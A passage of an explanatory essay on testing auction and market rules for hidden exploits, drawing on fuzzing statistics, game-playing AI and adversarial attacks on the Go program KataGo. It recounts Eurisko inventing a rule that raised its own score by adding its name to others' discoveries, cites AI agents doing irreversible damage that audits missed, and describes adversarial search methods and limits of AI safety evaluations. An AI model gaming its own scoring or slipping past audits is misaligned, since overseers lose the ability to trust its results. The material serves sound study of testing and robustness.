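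It is harder to show that a system is sound than to show that it is flawed. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before the tester has used up her planned budget, the probability that a valid procedure passes a sound system is no higher than its permitted error rate. They also prove that a pass certifies the whole system only if her search method would eventually find any failing group that exists. In their simulations, testers who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems with a known flaw. Those verdicts were correct only in the sense that the system had passed that particular audit. A tester who already knew where the flaw was could expose it in 15 to 25 observations.

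The guarantee also covers only failing groups above a minimum size, which in these experiments was 5 per cent of all inputs. Ana's window covers 0.17 per cent of the bids between $0 and $60, so rules containing it could pass such an audit even if the tester made no mistakes.

### Estimating faults that nobody has seen

Software engineers have the same problem when a fuzzer, a program that bombards other software with random or altered inputs, runs for days without causing a crash. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a solution from ecology. If an ecologist catches many insects and a large share belong to species she has seen only once, there are probably more species to come. The Good-Turing estimate puts a number on this:

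probability that the next observation is new ≈ species seen exactly once / observations so far

Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the Good-Turing estimator while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to *When To Stop Fuzzing* in The Fuzzing Book.

In Böhme's version, each input is an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the code. He ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on a library that decodes images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the next input had about a 7 in a million chance of taking a new path. After 24 hours the estimate was below one in a million. An input that causes a new kind of crash counts as a new species, so the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a new kind of crash. A market tester could do the same by recording which combinations of rules each simulated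 auction triggers. If 12 combinations have occurred exactly once in 10,000 auctions, the next auction has roughly a 0.12 per cent chance of triggering a new one.

Böhme also estimates how many paths remain. After 24 hours, the formula gave AFL's coverage as 97.9 per cent of the paths it could reach, which implies a total of about 5,200. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392, so the true coverage at 24 hours was no more than about 95 per cent. An engineer who stopped then, relying on the estimate, would have been somewhat overconfident.

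The likely reason is that AFL adapts. It keeps inputs that reach new code and builds on them, so its chance of finding a particular fault rises as it runs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for a fixed sampling process substantially understate the remaining risk of such a search. An engineer who relies on them may stop a campaign that needs to run orders of magnitude longer. Learning agents in a pretest build on earlier successes in much the same way, so these estimators would probably understate the remaining risk there too.

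With a fixed sampling process, the Good-Turing estimate can instead be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program in which one run enters a long, rarely used branch and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code. The estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain something seen only once, which gives 0.03. On real programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth of what it had been.

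*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that 300 hours of fuzzing without a find provides little or no evidence about the vulnerabilities that remain, partly because successive program outputs are not statistically independent. That seems too strong about what the same fuzzer will find next, which the estimates track fairly well on the programs tested. It is much more persuasive about vulnerabilities that somebody else might find. Böhme himself notes that his statistical claims hold only within AFL's search space, meaning the inputs it can generate from its starting files. Similarly, a pretest that varies only prices supports claims only about what participants can do by changing prices.

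### An opponent who chooses where to look

The rule of three, the evidential ceiling for a set of prompts and the Good-Turing estimate all apply to attempts made the way the tester made hers. A participant looking for profit has no reason to search that way. Random bidders would collect the $5 credit in Ana's auction once in 600 attempts, which would cost the auctioneer less than one cent per bid on average. A bidder who has read the rounding code would collect it every time, so the tester's estimate of 0.3 per cent or less, though correct for random bidders, would not apply.

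Kaur makes the general point that a clean test record puts no limit on the real harm rate without some assumption that connects the test inputs to the real ones. Suppose that harm occurs only in some region of possible inputs, and that real users are almost always in that region but the tests almost never are. The tests will come out clean while nearly every real use causes harm. More trials of the same kind don't help, because they only make the estimate for the tester's own inputs more precise.

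Such an assumption is hard to check in advance. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the prompts represent real attacks. A market designer is in a worse position before launch because there are no real bids to compare with the simulated ones.

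*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives a limit for testers who can observe only inputs and outputs. If a hidden condition triggers the harm, and the tests are expected to meet that condition about once or less, some error in the estimated risk will remain however the results are analysed. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not overcome this limit, but examining the system's internals can. Market designers have some advantage because they can read their own clearing code, while an AI company's outside testers often cannot see inside the model.

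In the easy and hard example, the designer worries about a hard exploit because a participant might search better than she can. She can't rule that out by testing the AI systems participants are likely to use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a system's capabilities. A system that fails to find an exploit in her laboratory may succeed with better instructions, more time or a participant's private data. Go programs have lost to opponents who steered the game into positions that the programs' self-play had rarely produced.

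### Measuring the detection rate

A null result can be strong evidence if the tester has measured how often her search succeeds. To measure this, she needs positive controls, which are test cases with a known exploit. Kaur observes that AI laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous capability for this purpose, but that almost none report how often their tests detect it. Without that detection rate, nobody can work out how strong the evidence from a null result is.

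In a market pretest, the designer could plant faults in copies of the rules. One copy might contain the rounding error, another a tie-breaking rule that favours late bids, and a third a payment for relieving congestion that participants can cause themselves. She should not reveal which copies contain faults to the people or programs running the search. She can estimate the false-alarm rate by including a second-price auction with no fault, since any gain the search reports from a false bid there must be a false alarm.

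A handful of planted exploits, used as controls, gives only a rough estimate of how often the search detects an exploit. If it finds eight of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 44 to 97 per cent. A null result on the real rules might then multiply the odds of an exploit by anything from 0.03 to 0.56. Even if the search finds all of 20 controls, its miss rate could still be 14 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than 1 per cent, the designer would need it to find all of 299 controls, by the same arithmetic as for clean trials.

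A measured detection rate can also be low. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports on AI agents that sometimes do irreversible damage while carrying out a task. The most capable model in the study caused damage on one of 20 tasks, and a single audit missed it 84 per cent of the time. One clean audit would therefore multiply the odds of that damage by 0.84, and it would take 18 independent clean audits to bring the multiplier below 0.05.

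The controls must also resemble the exploits the designer worries about. Local best response did far better against the simplest poker players than against a random one, and proximal policy optimisation did well on d'Eon and colleagues' small auctions but failed on the larger ones. People who plant exploits already know how they work, so they probably plant too many easy ones. The designer can partly correct for this by using faults that caused losses in real markets and took experts a long time to find, and by reporting detection rates for easy and hard controls separately.

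Separate rates for easy and hard exploits also help her decide how to spend the next part of her budget. Suppose that after the first null result in the easy and hard example, she runs a different, stronger search that has found 95 per cent of easy controls and 80 per cent of hard ones. If its misses are unrelated to those of the first search and it also finds nothing, the probability of an easy exploit falls to about 0.6 per cent and that of a hard one to 7 per cent. The total risk is then under 8 per cent, compared with 19 per cent after ten independent runs of the weaker search. This approach requires a search about as strong as the participants' own, which may be difficult to maintain as their tools improve.

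## Strategies that game-playing AI found and experts had missed

If experts who study a fixed set of rules for long enough find nearly all the good strategies, a designer has less to fear from participants who can search better. Games can test this, because people had often analysed them for decades or centuries before programs that search better arrived. The best-known cases are famous because a program found something new, so they show that experts can miss good strategies but not how often they do.

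### Go after 66 flat years

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles in the board game Go. AlphaGo had first learned from thousands of expert games and then played thousands more against versions of itself, according to Google DeepMind. Its 37th move in the second game, which it won, went against conventional teaching. AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose that move, according to Google Arts & Culture. It could still rate the move highly because it used a separate neural network to predict the winner from each position.

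One surprising move is weak evidence, since AlphaGo might have won with a conventional one. Lee said he wondered more broadly whether the moves he had learned were the right ones. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, using 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used KataGo, a later superhuman program, to compare the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after KataGo's preferred move.

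By this measure, the quality of professional play improved comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply after the victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. Players in that earlier period competed for titles and could study their predecessors' games, so a researcher looking at the flat trend in 2015 might have thought they were near the limit.

Shin and colleagues also identified the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in their data. After 2016, these new moves came earlier in the game and were better. Before AlphaGo, a new move scored on average 0.61 points lower on the quality index than a familiar one, but afterwards the gap was 0.09 points.

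Memorising the programs' moves could explain some of this improvement but not all of it, because quality also rose among the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among replies to opponents who had just left KataGo's preferred line. However, KataGo also scores the moves, so a player who picks up the programs' style may gain some points for style alone. Comparing play before and after 2016 also cannot separate the effect of AlphaGo's example from that of the training software that followed it.

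### Chess plans that grandmasters found unnatural

Computers had been beating the best chess players since 1997, but the early engines combined human chess knowledge with speed. AlphaZero started with none of that knowledge. People who studied its games noticed, among other patterns, that it often advanced the pawns at the edges of the board.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas that human players had not already named. They searched AlphaZero's internal representations of chess positions for patterns that accompany a plan. They kept a pattern only if it contained information absent from the representations of human games and a second AI could learn it from examples. They then turned the patterns into puzzles for four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, among the highest ratings in the world.

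Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved a new set built on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported percentages work out as follows:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
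| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 before the training to 24 on a second set of positions afterwards. This is encouraging but weak evidence of learning, because there was no untrained group for comparison and the second set may have been easier. The low initial scores also don't measure how much grandmasters have missed in chess, because the researchers chose positions where AlphaZero's ideas were unlike human ones.

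The grandmasters' comments help explain what they missed. In one position, AlphaZero's plan was to advance the pawn in front of its own king, which gained space and opened the board at a bad moment for the opponent. The grandmaster who studied this plan saw its point but called it "not natural". In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else. Schut and colleagues suspect the grandmasters fell back on familiar strategies. Principles such as keeping the king safe let players skip thousands of bad moves, but also lead them to overlook the few good moves that break those principles.

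### Poker for $144

Poker resembles a market more than Go or chess do, because players hide information from one another and more than two can take part. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random play and using no data from human games. Its training algorithm was a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, the method that worked best in d'Eon and colleagues' clock auctions. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During play, Pluribus refined the strategy it had learned by searching ahead from the current situation.

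Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of thirteen who had each won more than $1 million at the game. It won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A program with no advantage would do that well about 3 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

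Pluribus's play supported one piece of poker wisdom and contradicted another. Professionals think it is usually a mistake to limp, which means to match the big blind at the start of a hand instead of raising or folding. Pluribus tried limping early in its training and gradually gave it up, except in the one seat where the rules make it cheaper. Professionals also avoid the donk bet, which means opening a round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call. Pluribus made donk bets far more often than they did.

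The matches show that the strategy as a whole made money, but not how much of the profit came from donk bets or whether human players should make more of them. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), Michael Gagliano, one of the professionals who lost to Pluribus, says that people were not making several of its plays at all, especially its bet sizes. Another, Darren Elias, thought its main strength was randomising consistently, which people already try to do but mostly can't. So Pluribus may have owed part of its success to better execution of known ideas.

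### The fleet that broke a tournament

The oldest case is also the one most like a failed pretest. Traveller was a science-fiction war game whose tournament players each designed a fleet on a budget of one trillion imaginary credits, then fought other fleets. A ship had about 50 design parameters, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that the game's designers had analysed it with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. Their computer runs convinced them that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships. Most players entered similar fleets.

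Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, started his program Eurisko with a fleet of this kind. Eurisko altered the design, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and tried to extract a general rule from the result, such as "more armour is better". It used these rules to choose the next alterations. It ran some 10,000 battles, according to the journalist Johnson (1984) in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy sank about 15 of them in the first exchange and lost only 5 ships, but after five exchanges Eurisko still had 46 ships and the enemy had none. The fleet won the 1981 tournament, and most of its opponents surrendered early.

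Some of Eurisko's advantage came from details of the rules unrelated to naval strategy. One hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, and the ship kept fighting unimpaired. Eurisko also found a tiny, unarmed ship design that almost nothing could hit. While this ship stayed in the battle line, its owner could withdraw every other ship for repairs and then restart the battle, as often as necessary. Lenat calls these finds loopholes and traces them to rule interactions that the designers had not foreseen. A linear programme adds up separate contributions, so it would tend to miss such interactions.

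A tournament organiser's draft, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), supports Lenat's account. Complaints in the draft include missiles that weighed nothing and never ran out, ships that were statistically impossible to hit, and weapons that players bought only to absorb damage. Some games had gone on for more than 400 turns without a result. The draft also suggests that people could find the weaknesses themselves, since it reports that heavily defended "rocks" with nuclear missiles generally won that year's tournaments. Lenat reports that a similar, less extreme fleet came second to his, so at least one human player seems to have found what the designers' analysis had missed.

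The program's share of the credit is uncertain. Lenat checked its work about every 12 hours, removed rules he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent. A contributor to the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suspects that even 40 per cent is too high. Outsiders could not check for decades because, according to LessWrong, the code stayed private until Lenat's death in 2023.

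The organisers changed the rules for 1982, among other things banning repairs during battle. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Many of Eurisko's old designs were now illegal or useless. But it had also learned more general design rules, the most important being that the best value for a parameter was usually near an extreme but not at it. It used these rules to quickly produce a fleet of fast ships with no armour, and won again. The organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he did not enter.

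### Better play and harmful exploits

Only Eurisko clearly found exploits that undermined the purpose of the rules. The Traveller organisers wanted battles between plausible fleets, but got ships crewed to fit a rounding rule and opponents who resigned before firing. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and Pluribus beat their opponents by playing better, which is what the rules of Go, chess and poker are supposed to reward. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* explains that Brown and Sandholm's team withheld Pluribus's code because cheap superhuman players could disrupt online poker, but that danger came from the player's strength, not from a fault in the rules.

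One of the rules that Lenat's program Eurisko invented quickly rose to almost the highest possible score. Lenat eventually worked out that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had to move part of the scoring code to where Eurisko could not change it.

The two kinds of discovery have different consequences for a market designer. If bidders find a better strategy than her artificial participants did, her revenue forecast may be wrong while the rules still work as intended. If they find an exploit, the rules may stop working. Measured regret does not distinguish between the two, since both appear as a gain from deviating. The nearest economic parallel to the Traveller fleet is the self-made congestion in Pan and colleagues' battery market.

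### From games to markets

These results arguably extend to markets, because game experts had fixed rules, strong incentives and decades or centuries to study, and they still missed better strategies. A new market's rulebook may be only a few months old when trading begins. Lenat's program Eurisko found no powerful new methods in elementary mathematics, perhaps, he thought, because so many great minds had already studied it. He concluded from his failures that automated discovery works best in a field that people have explored little and that a computer can simulate, a description that fits a new set of market rules well.

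These results may not carry over to markets, because games suit computers unusually well. Their rules are exact, the score is clear, and simulating a game takes little computation. Poker shows that hidden information alone is not an obstacle, but the poker program Pluribus had the exact odds of every hidden card, while bidders don't have exact odds for a rival's valuation.

Feedback from a real market is also slow and noisy. Pluribus's lead over the professionals was about twice its standard error after 10,000 hands, even with a statistical technique that removed much of the luck. If a trading strategy had an advantage equally small relative to the noise, a participant in an electricity market that clears every half hour would need about seven months of live trading to see it that clearly. Pan and colleagues' simulator could run as many rounds in less than half a second, but the accuracy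 of its results depends on its assumptions about the other participants.

This protects the designer better against subtle strategies than against loopholes that a participant can find by reading the rules, such as the rounding of crew losses. The procedure that turns bids into payments is often as exact as the rules of a game, so a participant with the rulebook can simulate that part of the market about as well as the designer.

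A program that beats experts at first may not stay ahead. Brown and Sandholm point out that programs defeated top players at the computer games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but people learned to beat the programs with experience. They suggest this happened because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. Learning agents in a pretest often lack that guarantee too, so strategies that look strong in the simulation may start to lose once real participants have studied them.

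## Weaknesses in Go programs that self-play never found

KataGo, the Go program that Shin and colleagues used to score professional moves, learned by playing against itself. Self-play is a form of exploit search. If one copy of the program finds a way to beat the other, the next version trains on that game and learns to counter it. Idealised forms of self-play provably end in an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. KataGo played about 57 million games and became much stronger than any human. Enthusiasts and professionals had also practised with it since 2019, which gave many people a chance to notice a weakness.

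In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program only to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, using a weakness that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited before. This is close to a controlled experiment on how a search for exploits can fail, because KataGo's self-play training, a very large search, had missed the weakness and a search with a different design found it.

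### An opponent trained on one frozen target

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary program over about a million games, mostly against that copy and earlier versions of KataGo. The adversary trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could see KataGo's neural network output for any board position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but not the network's weights. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

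An untrained adversary loses every game to KataGo, so it has little to learn from. The same problem had stopped Timbers and colleagues' search in chess. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversary against weak early versions of KataGo first, switching to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the final version, they gradually let that version look further ahead.

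The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, the same kind of scoring trick that had beaten AlphaZero. Its training used only 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's, but the trick failed once KataGo looked more than a few moves ahead. The researchers patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the patch created a new weakness, because Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and beat the patched program, but not the original.

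### The ring

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, they found a much stronger attack. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it with a connected ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills the remaining gaps until it can capture the whole ring, which usually wins the game. KataGo could escape by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

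KataGo's strength depends on how many positions it examines before each move, and the researchers estimate that it is superhuman above 128. At 4,096 positions per move, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. The researchers also tested KataGo on five positions where it had its last chance to avoid losing, and it chose a losing move every time, even after examining a billion positions for each.

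Training the adversary took less than 2 per cent as many games as training KataGo and 14 per cent as much computing, or 10 per cent by a later estimate of KataGo's training. An earlier version of the adversary, with about half as much training, won 94 per cent of its games against the patched KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

The adversary played badly against people. It played over 2,300 games on KGS, an online Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. A novice on the research team also beat it. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. A tester who selected artificial participants for general skill would have rejected the adversary.

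The adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played, although it still planned its moves as if its opponent were KataGo. After studying the adversary's games, a Go expert on the team played without computer help and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. The expert won again after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs. Finding the attack took the equivalent of over 2,000 days of computation on one graphics processor, but people could then learn it from game records and use it against programs they had no copy of. A market exploit could spread from one participant to others in the same way.

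### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary hardly ever beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50 per cent more training, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the new version at 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. For one, they alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the other, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small patches. Wu had suggested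 that such a network might use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, and so misjudge large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

All three defended programs usually beat the original adversary but lost to new ones. The researchers made most of the new adversaries by training earlier ones further, and the computing shares below include that earlier training.

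| Defence | Adversary's training computing as a share of the target's | Adversary's win rate, by positions the target examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| Constructed positions, May 2024 | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
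| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

The adversary that won 91 per cent of its games got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repetition stopped KataGo from recapturing. This weakness did not involve a ring, and training on ring positions had not fixed it. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both December attacks to KataGo's training, and the attacks' win rates fell to 0 and 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 75 per cent of its games with a larger ring. They started from an existing adversary and trained it for a further 293 processor-days, while KataGo's training took more than 41,000.

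The nine rounds of attack and defence made KataGo harder to beat. The adversary with 5 per cent of the computing won almost no games when its target looked further ahead. But the defended program became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 per cent of its games to the version it started from.

The transformer result shows that the ring weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. It is weak evidence of how little computing an attacker needs, because the transformer had little training and its adversary had used more than four times as much computing. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause of the weakness, since playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may do little to make a program explore.

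The nine rounds also show that a failed search can be misleading. In rounds five, six and eight, the new adversary did poorly against any target that examined 16 or more positions per move. A tester who looked only at those rounds might have concluded that the defence was working. But the adversary from round nine could beat every earlier version of the target, even at 4,096 positions per move, so the searches in those three rounds had missed a weakness. Two of them were short, at about 300 processor-days each, but the other used 862, close to the ninth round's 1,005.

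Across all nine rounds, training adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training defences against the attacks the researchers had already found.

### Results since 2024

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that alternating convolutional and transformer layers in one network can help. On 24 recorded games by the ring adversary, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 24 per cent for this network and 70 per cent for a purely convolutional network of the same depth. But the recorded attacks were on KataGo, not on the new network, and KataGo's own patched versions had also resisted known attacks before new adversaries beat them.

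The latest network that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024, the month KataGo began releasing larger ones. KataGo's website lists further software and networks from 2025. It is an open question whether the newer networks still have the ring weakness. Adversaries beat the patched versions of May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 in turn, so it would be rash to assume later patches have removed it.

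*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a newer search method, MADRID, which looks for varied situations in which a program plays badly. It doesn't train an opponent, so it should run faster than the attack on KataGo, and it works on any kind of program.

### Broad and targeted search

KataGo's training had to prepare it for any strong opponent, in every position that good play was likely to reach. The adversary needed only one way to beat a single opponent that never changed, and it could predict that opponent's replies. It succeeded with 10 to 14 per cent of KataGo's computing and far fewer games, so search power depends on more than the amount of computing and the number of games played.

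Skill at ordinary play may even hinder a targeted search for weaknesses. When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from KataGo's own network, its win rate had not risen after 50 million training steps, by which point other adversaries had clearly improved. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that a player who put stones on random legal points won every game against an early KataGo network that did not look ahead. Self-play had prepared that network only for opponents that played like it.

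Artificial participants that learn by trading with copies of themselves have the same limitation. They test the rules against opponents who behave much as they do, but real participants may behave differently. A designer can add targeted searches by retraining one participant at a time, as Xu and colleagues did. The Go results suggest running several of these searches from different starting points, including untrained agents, and keeping any agent that makes money, even if it otherwise trades badly. She should also be slow to stop a search that seems stuck. The original ring adversary made little progress for a few hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against strong versions of KataGo.

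### A player is not a set of rules

Wang and colleagues found a weakness in a Go program, whereas a market designer is testing rules. The ring adversary's captures were legal, so they give no reason to change the rules of Go. A second-price auction does not estimate who is winning, so it cannot have the same weakness. The experiments are direct evidence about what self-play misses and how well patches hold up. They apply to market rules only by analogy, in that rules can also contain a fault that a broad search misses, like the rounding error in Ana's auction.

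The analogy is closer when the mechanism is a trained network, as in RegretNet. Such an auction might handle unusual bids as badly as KataGo handles rings, and a bidder with a copy of the network could search for those bids. Learned trading programs are closer still, because they are players, as KataGo is. A participant who found a weakness in a rival's program could profit from it even if the market's rules had no fault.

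Real market participants would find some attacks harder than Wang and colleagues did. Their adversary had a copy of its opponent to practise on, and the opponent did not adapt during the games. A trader rarely has a copy of a rival's program, and a rival who keeps losing money will probably change strategy. Neither obstacle applies to an exploit that depends only on the rules, because participants can simulate the rules, which stay the same until the designer changes them.

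## Whether designers can match participants' search power

A simple race model shows how hard it is for a designer to find the exploits that participants would otherwise find later. Suppose that every attempt, by anyone, has the same independent probability p of finding a given exploit. The designer makes n attempts before launch and removes the exploit if she finds it. Participants together make N attempts afterwards. Then

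chance that the exploit survives the pretest and participants find it = (1 − p)^n × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

Suppose each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of finding an exploit. A designer who makes 10,000 attempts has a 90.5 per cent chance of missing it. If participants make a million attempts, they will almost certainly find it, so the chance that the designer misses the exploit and participants find it is about 90 per cent. The million attempts could come from 1,000 firms that each make 1,000 attempts, a tenth as many as the designer.

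| Change to the example | Chance that the exploit survives and participants find it |
|---|---|
| No change | 90% |
| The designer's attempts overlap so much that they are worth only 100 independent ones | almost 100% |
| Participants' attempts overlap so much that they are worth only 1,000 independent ones | 0.9% |
| Each of the designer's attempts is 10 times as likely to succeed | 37% |
| Each of the designer's attempts is 100 times as likely to succeed | less than 0.01% |

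When an exploit is rare, the designer's chance of finding it depends roughly on n times p, where n is the number of simulation runs and p is the chance that the agents find it in a single run. Agents that are ten times more likely to find it in each run therefore help about as much as ten times as many runs.

The designer is better protected when participants search with the same AI system, because both sides then have the same blind spots. Suppose that a system has a 50 per cent chance of being able to find the exploit at all, and that if it can, each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. If both sides use this system, the chance that the designer misses the exploit in 10,000 attempts and participants then find it is about 0.002 per cent. If participants use a different system with the same odds but unrelated blind spots, the chance is 25 per cent.

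Some exploits in real rules may be much harder to find than others. Suppose there are seven, where each attempt has a one in 100 chance of finding the easiest, and each of the others is ten times harder to find than the last. If the designer makes 10,000 attempts and participants make a million, participants can expect to find about two exploits that the designer missed. If both sides make ten times as many attempts, the expected number is still about two. If only the designer does, it falls to about one. So a larger pretest helps only if participants' attempts grow more slowly than the designer's.

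### Computing and strength in board games

An older experiment supports part of this model. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Over a wide range, a program trained with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of computing and the highest number won. In that simpler game, a player with 100 times as many draws as its opponent wins 99 per cent of the time. On the evidence so far, Jones calls this resemblance serendipity. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a similarly regular relation between computing and playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago.

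More computing gives no advantage once both sides play perfectly. Jones's best programs matched perfect play on boards up to nine cells wide, and the largest took under three hours to train on one graphics card. Each extra row and column multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by about seven, so shrinking the board from nine cells wide to six would cut it by a factor of about 340. A designer who can shrink the game may therefore gain more than one who buys more processors.

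These results concern skill at ordinary play. A search that targets a particular opponent can do much better than its compute would suggest. For example, an adversary beat the Go program KataGo using a fraction of KataGo's compute.

### What favours participants

Participants search after the rules are final, while the designer may have spent much of her search budget on drafts. If she changes a tie-breaking rule the week before launch, some of her earlier null results no longer apply.

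Participants need to find only one exploit that the designer missed. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of finding a particular exploit, the chance that participants find it and the designer misses it is 25 per cent. This is the highest that chance can be when both sides search equally hard, however easy or hard the exploit is to find. But if the rules contain ten such exploits, and the searches for them are independent, the chance that participants find at least one that the designer missed is 94 per cent.

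Many participants can share the cost of searching without agreeing to do so, because each one pays for its own attempts. Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules, provide evidence of that cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* describes an experiment in which AI agents examined 2,849 new contracts and found two flaws that nobody had reported. For GPT-5, the search cost about $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and the simulated theft brought in $3,694. The gain was small, but at such prices people with no stake in a market can afford to look for faults in it.

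Participants' fastest-growing advantage is access to AI models released after the test. Suppose the designer and the participants each make a million attempts, and each attempt with today's models has a one in ten million chance of finding a particular exploit. The chance that the designer misses the exploit and the participants find it is 8.6 per cent. If the participants instead use a later model that is 100 times as likely to find it on each attempt, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

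Progress on some tasks in 2026 was fast enough to make a large jump plausible. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, as a newcomer to a market might. The best score around the beginning of June 2026 was 1.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test software. With software suited to it, Astra scored up to 99.9 per cent and, in one configuration, needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in the number of actions needed. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so the results show how suddenly a skill can improve, but not how well Astra would exploit a market.

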